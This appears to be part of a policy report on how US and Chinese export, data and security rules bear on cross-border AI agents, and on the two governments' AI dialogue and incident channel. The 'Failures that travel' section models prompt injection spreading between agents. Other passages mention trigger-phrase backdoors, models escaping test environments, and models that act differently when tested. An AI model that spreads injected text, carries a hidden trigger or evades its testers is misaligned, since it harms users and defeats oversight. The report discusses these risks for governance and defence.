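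This makes cloud distribution a borderline case. When Amazon runs GLM-5.3 on its own servers, the model has left China, even though customers use it through a programming interface. Zhipu usually publishes its models' weights, and the draft would not cover models released that way. A closed Chinese model on Amazon's servers would probably need a licence if it contained listed technology.

Exports that would get automatic licences include new open-source releases, Chinese companies' own computing centres abroad, joint research that uses foreign resources, and work on international standards. The spokesperson said that companies could basically export as soon as they had reported it. The licence for standards work would help Comparin's proposal, because an engineer from Ant Group could bring listed agent technology to the ITU after filling in a form. The United States also makes an exception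 for standards work in its export rules.

The public could comment until 15 November, but one part of the policy took effect at once. Until the final list comes into force, companies must register before they export any of the 40 technologies, even if the export had already begun. They have to register if they:

- sell the technology, or intellectual property in it, to a foreign buyer;
- license it for use abroad;
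- come under foreign ownership or control, if they own the technology;
- receive a specific instruction from the ministry.

Companies must state on the form who is receiving the technology, what the recipient will use it for and how much the recipient is paying. Ting Peng, a trade lawyer quoted in China Money Network's *China Proposes New Export Controls on AI Technology* (2026), pointed out that registration affects investments and company sales as well as ordinary technology deals. Beijing's decision in the spring to block the foreign purchase of Manus shows how seriously it takes such sales. Huawei may also have to register the patents it is selling to Qualcomm if any of them cover a listed technology, unless the ministry treats published patents as public knowledge.

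Registration can be quick. *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) reports that by 22 October, six days after the announcement, DeepSeek and another Chinese developer, MiniMax, had registered to release models openly and license them abroad. The news came from a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster when the government wanted to reassure foreign customers, so a less famous company may wait longer.

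The exclusion for online access could also change. AsiaOne's article mentions a July Reuters report that officials had talked with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI (Zhipu's name abroad) about limiting foreign access to China's most advanced models. If the government did that, American developers could suddenly lose online access to a model, though they would keep any weights they had already downloaded.

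### Sending personal data abroad

American restrictions on sharing personal data depend mainly on who receives it and how much they receive. A Justice Department rule in force since April 2025 limits what American companies may give to companies in China and five other countries. It covers passport numbers and other identifiers once a company shares data on more than 100,000 Americans with the same Chinese company within 12 months. For financial or health data, the threshold is 10,000 people. People count toward these thresholds even if the company encrypts their data or removes their names.

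Above these thresholds, an American company may not sell the data to a Chinese one. It may hire a Chinese company to process the data but must follow the government's security requirements. The rule exempts transfers that are an ordinary part of travel or of buying goods and services.

A 2024 law bars data brokers from passing any amount of Americans' sensitive data to companies under Chinese control. Data brokers are companies that trade in information they did not collect from the person concerned. A company that forwards someone's data at that person's request does not count as a broker.

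Under China's Personal Information Protection Law of 2021, a company that sends personal data abroad normally has to pass a security assessment by the CAC, obtain a certificate, or sign a standard contract with the foreign recipient and file it. This was a heavy burden for small businesses, and in March 2024 the CAC exempted transfers that are necessary for a contract with the person whose data is sent, such as hotel bookings, flight bookings and cross-border payments. It also exempted data that a company collected abroad and only processed in China, if the company adds no personal data from within China.

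For transfers outside these exemptions, the requirements depend on how many people's data a company sends and whether the data is sensitive. A company that doesn't operate critical infrastructure can send non-sensitive data on fewer than 100,000 people a year without any of the three procedures. It needs the CAC's assessment to send non-sensitive data on more than a million people or sensitive data on more than 10,000. Critical infrastructure operators need the assessment regardless of the number. A company whose transfer is exempt must still tell people who will receive their data and why.

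### The room in Hangzhou

The traveller in Chicago would meet nearly all of these rules in a single booking.

| Part of the booking | American rules | Chinese rules | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model behind the assistant | The DeepSeek order, if a civilian agency uses the assistant | The draft export controls, if a Chinese company installs listed technology abroad | A private traveller can use a model from either country |
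| The network call to the hotel's agent | No export licence for an ordinary booking request | The draft excludes online access | The call can go ahead |
| The passport number | The Justice Department's rule, with an exemption for travel | The personal data law, with an exemption for hotel bookings | The assistant can send it for the booking |
| The payment | Sanctions checks by the bank, and an exemption for payment data | A licence for the payment company, and an exemption for payment data | A licensed company can collect the money |

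So no rule in the table blocks the booking. Problems start when a company does something slightly different with the same technology.

For example, the choice of server can affect whether the rule applies. If the assistant's developer uses DeepSeek's own service, every message sent to the model goes to China, including those about trips to Paris and back pain. The travel exemption would be hard to apply to all of these messages. Once they contain health data on more than 10,000 users, the developer needs the security measures that apply to hiring a Chinese company. If the developer instead runs the same model on Amazon's servers, the data can stay in the United States and the rule may not apply.

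Suppose an American travel company sends the passport numbers and card details of 1,000 new customers a month to the Chinese company that runs the hotel's AI agent. After a year, it has shared data on 12,000 people, which is above the threshold for financial data but well below the threshold for identifiers. The exemptions cover the data the Chinese company needs for bookings and payments, but they would not cover an agreement to sell it the same customers' spending histories for advertising, which the rule prohibits at that scale.

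The count is separate for each Chinese recipient, so whether a company passes the threshold depends partly on how the system is designed. An American company that deals directly with 500 hotels might stay below the threshold with each one, but would pass it quickly if one Chinese platform handled the bookings for all of them. A gateway between protocols would concentrate data in the same way.

Agents also tend to share too much. A hotel booking form asks for a name, dates and a passport number, but an agent writing in ordinary language may add that the traveller is diabetic and will be visiting a client on Thursday. The hotel does not need to know about the client, so the exemptions for necessary or ordinary transfers may not cover sending that detail. Developers could put personal data in fixed fields, as with prices, and keep it out of free text.

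Federal employees are a harder case. The DeepSeek order probably doesn't stop an agency from booking a room through a hotel's AI agent that runs on DeepSeek, because a hotel room is not information technology. But the hotel's agent would still receive an official's name, passport number and travel dates, which is close to the kind of exposure that worries DHS, so an agency would be wise to book by telephone.

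Data law can also complicate disputes after the trip. If the hotel charges too much and the traveller sues in Illinois, the hotel needs approval from the Chinese authorities before it gives an American court personal data stored in China. The assistant should keep its own copies of the evidence, because a signed chain of grants is less useful if half of the evidence cannot leave Hangzhou.

Data law therefore matters more than export law for agents that communicate across the border, but mostly at high volumes or when companies reuse the data. Export law becomes more important when a company wants to deliver the agent itself. If the Chinese company licensed its booking software to a hotel chain in Chicago, it would first have to check whether the software was among the 23 AI technologies, though an ordinary booking agent is unlikely to be.

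### Security and its costs

DHS issued its order because DeepSeek keeps data on servers in China, where the authorities have broad powers to access private companies' systems. DHS said officials' prompts could reveal sensitive information about Americans or government programmes. It also cited research that found critical vulnerabilities in DeepSeek's iPhone app, and warned that the models may contain malware.

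The argument about data is convincing for DeepSeek's own app and service. It is much weaker for a copy of R1 on Microsoft's servers, which need not send anything to DeepSeek. The case against that copy depends on the model itself. Developers can train a model to misbehave only when it reads a particular phrase, and an agency could easily miss this in testing. But the published account of the order cites no example from DeepSeek's models, and the same worry applies to every Chinese model that DHS did not restrict. Mao Ning, the Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson, accused Washington of "overstretching the concept of national security".

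In October, China's commerce ministry also made a security case for controls. Its spokesperson said AI that generates malicious code could attack infrastructure, defence and government systems, and that controls would help keep AI under human control. The spokesperson added that other major economies have similar controls and that China's are not aimed at any country. Analysts quoted by Global Times gave a more commercial reason. China used to import most of its technology, they said, and now has its own to protect. American officials say much the same about chips, and AsiaOne reports that the chip controls have helped keep OpenAI and Anthropic ahead, although Chinese companies are finding ways around them.

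Chen Jing, of the Beijing research institute quoted in Global Times, said that chip controls and investment scrutiny risk making AI more expensive and splitting supply chains. In July researchers at the Shanghai University of International Business and Economics described American policy in 2026 as restriction, then relaxation, then restriction again. They warned that Chinese companies abroad now face cloud limits and security reviews by customers, and must prove where their technology came from. They said companies making agents are among those under the most pressure.

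Some Americans agree, including some with a commercial interest. Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia called the chip controls a failure in May 2025, saying that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from about 95 per cent to 50 per cent since the start of the Biden administration and that Chinese rivals had gained. This is good evidence of what the controls cost Nvidia, but weaker evidence against the policy, because the officials behind it had accepted lost sales in order to slow China's progress in AI.

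After China's October announcement, Wendy Cutler, a former American trade negotiator, told reporters that it showed how fragile the trade truce was and that Washington might soon answer with restrictions of its own. Large companies can afford lawyers to follow each change in the rules, but a small booking platform that receives a few foreign requests a week may refuse them all, including those that both countries allow.

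## Talks between the two governments on AI

The two governments can change these rules at any time, and their officials have met to discuss AI since 2024. The public summaries of those talks mostly cover the dangers of AI. None of the official summaries from 2026 mentions the protocols, certificates or grants that an AI assistant in Chicago needs to book a room in Hangzhou.

### From Geneva to Washington

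Xi and President Joe Biden agreed to start official talks on AI at their San Francisco summit in 2023. Officials first met on 14 May 2024 in Geneva, where they discussed technical risks and global governance, according to the Chinese state broadcaster's *中美AI “拐点”？* (2026). That November, in Lima, the two presidents affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, and that both countries should develop military AI cautiously and responsibly. The nuclear statement is probably the clearest commitment on AI the two governments have made, though it required little change from either, since neither had announced any plan to let a machine make that decision.

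Trump visited China in May 2026 and agreed with Xi to hold government talks on AI, according to the broadcaster. Kevin Rudd, who heads the Asia Society, an American think tank, told the broadcaster that the two sides had also agreed in principle that month on a channel for AI incidents.

The two governments worked out the details in about ten days in September. Curi and Caputo (2026) reported in *U.S. open to discuss AI "shared risks" with China, Bessent says* that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was open to discussing risks that both countries share. On 20 September, at trade talks in Manhattan, Bessent proposed that the countries alert each other to AI incidents. According to Stanciuc (2026) in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, the proposal left out chip export controls, and Beijing did not immediately say whether it accepted. Xi arrived in Washington on 23 September.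 By the time he left on 25 September, he and Trump had agreed to set up an AI dialogue and the alert channel.

According to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), China's commerce ministry described the Manhattan session as the two countries' "first dialogue" on AI under their trade consultation mechanism. Manhattan was therefore the first round run by trade negotiators, not the first official round, which took place in Geneva.

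Trade negotiators meet often and can get their presidents' attention, which helps. But they are not the people who would investigate a rogue agent in an emergency, and a quarrel over tariffs could hold up the AI talks. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that the trade truce lasts only until 10 January 2027.

### Two versions of the agreement

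The two governments published almost identical sentences about what they had agreed. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both. The White House wrote of a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" that would next meet "by November 2026" and a channel for "SI incidents", while China's State Council wrote of an "AI Dialogue" that would next meet "in November 2026" and a channel for "AI incidents".

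Trump calls AI in general "super intelligence". He thinks "artificial" sounds fake, and on 29 September he ordered the US government to stop using "artificial intelligence". The White House said that both leaders had agreed on the new term, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), but the Chinese text doesn't use it. Researchers usually reserve "superintelligence" for a system far more capable than any human, so an official who took the term literally could conclude that there are no "super intelligence" incidents to report yet, though nobody seems to intend that. Anyone drafting a definition would still first have to decide which systems it covers, including whether it covers a hotel's booking agent.

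Bessent has given the fullest American account of the plan. On 10 November he told a dinner of the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York that the dialogue was meant to guard against shared risk and prevent misunderstandings. He expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping "human judgement firmly in command". They were also setting up a direct channel to alert each other promptly to serious incidents involving their own models. His remarks appear in Anadolu Agency's *US, China to cooperate on managing AI risks* (2026).

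China's summary of the September agreement mentions only risks and benefits, not testing or human control, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Xi came closer to Bessent's list on 19 November, when he met Trump in Shenzhen during a summit of Asia-Pacific economies. He said the countries should coordinate against AI safety risks and always keep AI under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). The two governments' statements on human control are similar, but China has said nothing comparable about exchanging methods for testing models before release.

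### Who would call whom

The two published texts specify only that the channel is for incidents. According to Bessent, the incident has to be serious, and the country whose model caused it should promptly warn the other. An official using the channel would still need to know what counts as serious, whether "promptly" means an hour or a week, which office to contact in the other country and what that office should do next.

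It is also unclear whether the channel is working. Rudd said in early October that he understood it had begun to operate. Five weeks later Bessent, who is in a better position to know, said the countries were still establishing it.

Christopher LaRoche warned in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, according to an EconoTimes summary, that without shared criteria one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack. Suppose a Chinese bank finds an unknown agent copying its customer files, and the traffic comes from a data centre in Virginia. The agent could belong to American spies, to criminals who rented the servers, or to a company whose test went wrong. An American official who knew it was a test could clear up the confusion with one message. But under Bessent's description the Americans have to call first, and they may not yet know what happened. The Chinese side would want to be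 able to ask the Americans whether the agent is theirs. The official texts don't rule that out, and using the channel to ask may prove more useful than using it to notify.

Supporters compare the plan to the "red telephone" of the Cold War. Chris Lehane, who runs global policy at OpenAI, told the state broadcaster that the company had discussed a basic mechanism of that kind. The real hotline between Moscow and Washington, which opened in August 1963, was an encrypted telegraph link. It connected the leaders who controlled the weapons, whereas the first people to learn of an AI incident usually work for a company. In June 2026 an American developer's agent entered a health data system belonging to another country's government, and the developer did not tell that government until September. A channel between governments would be of little use after such a delay, so each country also needs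 a domestic rule on how soon developers must report incidents.

Open models make Bessent's phrase "its AI models" difficult to apply. A closed American model usually runs on servers that its developer controls or can monitor. But anyone can download Alibaba's Qwen and run it in Brazil, and Alibaba may never learn what the model did there. If each country has to report on every model it produced, China would be responsible for thousands of copies it can't monitor. If each reports only on systems that its own companies operate, nobody may be responsible for the copy in Brazil.

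A military incident might not belong in this channel. In September the two armed forces also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (2026). According to CNN, as cited by the state broadcaster, US forces prepared to board a merchant ship after an analyst's chatbot misidentified its cargo, and stopped only when an officer rechecked the report. If the ship had been Chinese, officials would have had to decide quickly whether to use this channel or the military one.

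Two Chinese analysts at Tsinghua University made practical suggestions in interviews for China Daily's *Experts see scope for China-US cooperation on AI risks* (2026). Sun Chenghao wants each country to name the responsible departments, list the incidents that require notice and have officials meet technical experts regularly. Zhou Bo wants clear conditions for when one side should contact the other.

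*中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a post by Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, argues that the rules should also set deadlines, specify what information to share and set out what happens when a country fails to report. The last provision would be hard to enforce. To show that Washington had hidden an incident, Beijing would have to prove what American officials knew and when, and its best evidence might come from spying.

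### The round planned for November

It is not clear whether the November round took place, and no list of participants or result has been confirmed. On 8 October a Bloomberg reporter asked the Chinese foreign ministry when the round would be held and whether senior officials would attend. Mao Ning, the spokesperson, told the reporter to ask the responsible department, according to a Beijing Daily report carried by Wallstreetcn. By 17 November neither government had announced a date. A week later *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an opinion piece by Gilad Abiri in the business magazine Caixin, carried a caption that still described the round as set for November.

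The leaders' meeting in Shenzhen doesn't settle the matter. Bessent had said he would be there, and the White House's phrase "by November" is broad enough to include a conversation about AI on the sidelines. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that Trump and Xi agreed on minimum guardrails for AI safety. Xinhua's account contains no such agreement, although it reports an intention to draw up an action plan for the whole relationship. Until one of the governments publishes a text, it is safer to treat the guardrails as discussed rather than agreed.

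The September talks produced little detail either. A person on the Chinese negotiating side told Yuyuan Tantian that time had been very short, so the two countries had left specific issues for November. Yuyuan Tantian suggested three: how to grade AI risks, how to report incidents, and how to bring more countries into the discussion. Abiri proposed a fourth, which is what developers must do before they release a system.

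Agents come up in this debate mainly as a danger. Sun lists loss of control over agents among the risks the two countries share, along with AI-assisted cyberattacks and biological threats. Neither the official summaries nor Yuyuan Tantian's list mentions agent identity or interoperability. Officials may have raised these topics privately, but they could easily have signaled this, because China's July initiative on agents already includes a call for common standards.

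### Reporting incidents and connecting agents

The incident channel and the technical work of connecting large numbers of agents, including any agreement on a single message format, could each succeed without the other. Officials would run the channel and engineers would connect the agents, and the two efforts would require different commitments.

| | Reporting incidents | Connecting agents |
|---|---|---|
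| Purpose | To warn the other government when a system causes serious harm or may do so | To let agents from different companies do ordinary work together |
| Who does the work | Government departments, and the companies that inform them | Engineers at companies and standards bodies, with regulators deciding which credentials to accept |
| What they must agree on | Which incidents to report, how soon and in how much detail | Message formats, the meaning of terms, proof of identity and limits on authority |
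| What they must reveal | Failures that may be embarrassing or secret | Specifications that anyone may read |
| How often they use it | A few times a year, with luck | Every time an agent books a room |

Comparin's call in Wuzhen belongs almost entirely in the right-hand column, and the presidents' agreement belongs in the left. A breakthrough in the government talks therefore wouldn't mean that agents could work together better.

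The two overlap on identity. Suppose the company behind the Chicago assistant releases a faulty update, and 40,000 copies of the assistant start repeatedly booking the same rooms in Hangzhou. If the assistants carry no recognised identity, the Chinese booking platform receives a surge of requests from American addresses, and its operator may report an attack. With certificates, the operator can tell that every request comes from one developer's product. It can then block those assistants, telephone the developer and keep serving everybody else, perhaps without either government needing to hear about it.

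A working channel could also help Chinese regulators. A regulator who cannot find out what happened has good reason to block every American assistant until somebody explains. With the channel, the regulator could get an answer the same day and block only the faulty product. This would matter to companies deciding whether to accept foreign agents, because a sudden ban on all of them could cost far more than one bad update.

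But officials shouldn't delay either project until the other is finished. If they insisted on a common identity system before they exchanged warnings, they could spend years arguing about certificate authorities while incidents went unreported. They could start exchanging warnings with a telephone number and a short list of reportable events.

### Failures that travel

Connecting more agents also creates more ways for a failure to spread across the border. For example, a prompt injection could make an agent pass the same hidden text to every agent it deals with. Each infected agent would infect, on average, the number of agents it contacts multiplied by the chance that the text works on each one. The outbreak grows if this product is above one and shrinks if it is below one.

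In the public competition that Dziemian and colleagues reported, about 3 per cent of attack attempts succeeded. At that rate, an agent that contacts 20 others infects 0.6 of them on average. A hundred infected agents would produce 60 new cases, then 36, and about 8 at the fifth step. If each agent contacts 50 others with the same success rate, it infects 1.5 on average, and the same hundred would lead to about 760 new cases at the fifth step.

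These calculations are rough. A message that spreads itself has to fool an agent and also get the agent to send it on, which is presumably harder than what the contestants did. But many agents run on the same few models, so a text that fools one may fool thousands. A network could have a very low average rate and still have one message spread to many agents.

The usual reply is that common identity and logs make such failures traceable. If each agent signs its messages and records what it receives, an investigator can trace the hidden text from the hotel's agent back to a travel agency's agent, and then to the first agent. The registers can then suspend the infected agents, and the companies can see who else received the text. If the systems were not connected, agents would still pick up hidden instructions from foreign websites, and the investigator would have much less evidence.

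This reply is good but incomplete, because tracing starts after the damage. Agents can exchange messages in seconds, while an investigator in Chicago may wait days for a log from Hangzhou. Limiting how many strangers an agent may contact in an hour would slow the spread before anyone had traced anything. In the example above, a limit of 20 contacts instead of 50 would make the outbreak die out.

The logs would also be in two countries, under two sets of data laws. Companies could make them easier to share by keeping a record of each exchange containing only the identifiers of both agents, the task number, the time in a common time zone and a digital fingerprint of the message, with no personal data. Investigators could then match the two countries' records of an exchange without learning who was travelling.

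Traceability is weakest against agents that enter a system without permission, because they won't present a certificate. Dylan Welch's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety* (German Marshall Fund, 2026) lists several incidents from the summer of 2026 in which models got out of their test environments or acted beyond what their testers intended. American companies had developed most of the models, but one was Kimi-K3, from the Chinese developer Moonshot. Common identity for agents would help the victim of a break-in rule out the agents it had admitted. To find the intruder, the victim would still need ordinary forensic work and probably a call to the other government.

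### Hopes and doubts

At a Brookings Institution discussion on 6 October, Kyle Chan, a fellow at the Washington think tank, suggested starting with what he calls "selective sharing" (China Daily, *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue*, 2026). The two sides would exchange limited information about incidents, at first perhaps only what is already public, and share more over time. His proposal is much less than Yuyuan Tantian wants, but it looks more likely to last if relations worsen, because neither side would have made commitments it could break. Chan also thinks it is important to keep the talks official, since people on the Chinese side need approval from the top before they can engage.

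At the same event, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment hoped for something "short of cooperation" but better than unbridled competition. He suggested that technical experts compare ways to test models that behave differently when they notice they are being tested, and ways to build test environments that models can't escape. Both countries have these problems and can discuss them without accepting limits on their own models.

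James Andrew Lewis of the Center for European Policy Analysis, who has negotiated with China, was more sceptical. Asked whether arms control was a suitable model, he answered, "The short answer is no." He said the two countries see the risks differently and lack the data that such negotiations need. He thought standards, principles and guidelines were more realistic subjects. That sounds encouraging for Comparin, although Lewis was talking about how to govern AI, not how agents exchange messages.

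Before the Washington summit, Samm Sacks of Johns Hopkins University said a formal agreement might be "near impossible" but was unnecessary. In Sacks's view, Trump and Xi only needed to create political space by acknowledging that AI poses risks to both countries. They have since done roughly that. Welch, writing the same month, advised low expectations because earlier talks had produced little except frustration, but thought new talks could help the two governments prepare for more serious coordination.

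Most of these doubts are about binding limits on what each country may build, and on that point the doubters have the stronger argument. On the day he met Xi in Shenzhen, Trump told the region's leaders that the United States opposed global regulation of AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). An incident channel and a shared protocol for agents wouldn't require either country to build less, so Trump could support both and still oppose global regulation.

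The officials' view of each other is a bigger obstacle. China has answered American complaints about malicious distillation by accusing the United States of suppressing Chinese companies to build a monopoly, according to ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026). Trump has argued that regulating AI at home would help China overtake America. China's state broadcaster called the incident channel an important breakthrough, but later in the same programme said Washington protects its technological monopoly by rejecting multilateral cooperation and shutting China out.

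New American restrictions on AI chips came just before the Shenzhen meeting, and CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reports that analysts expect them to test the improvement in relations. George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy in Washington, told CNA that the two governments might prefer to show progress first on something easier, such as farm trade.
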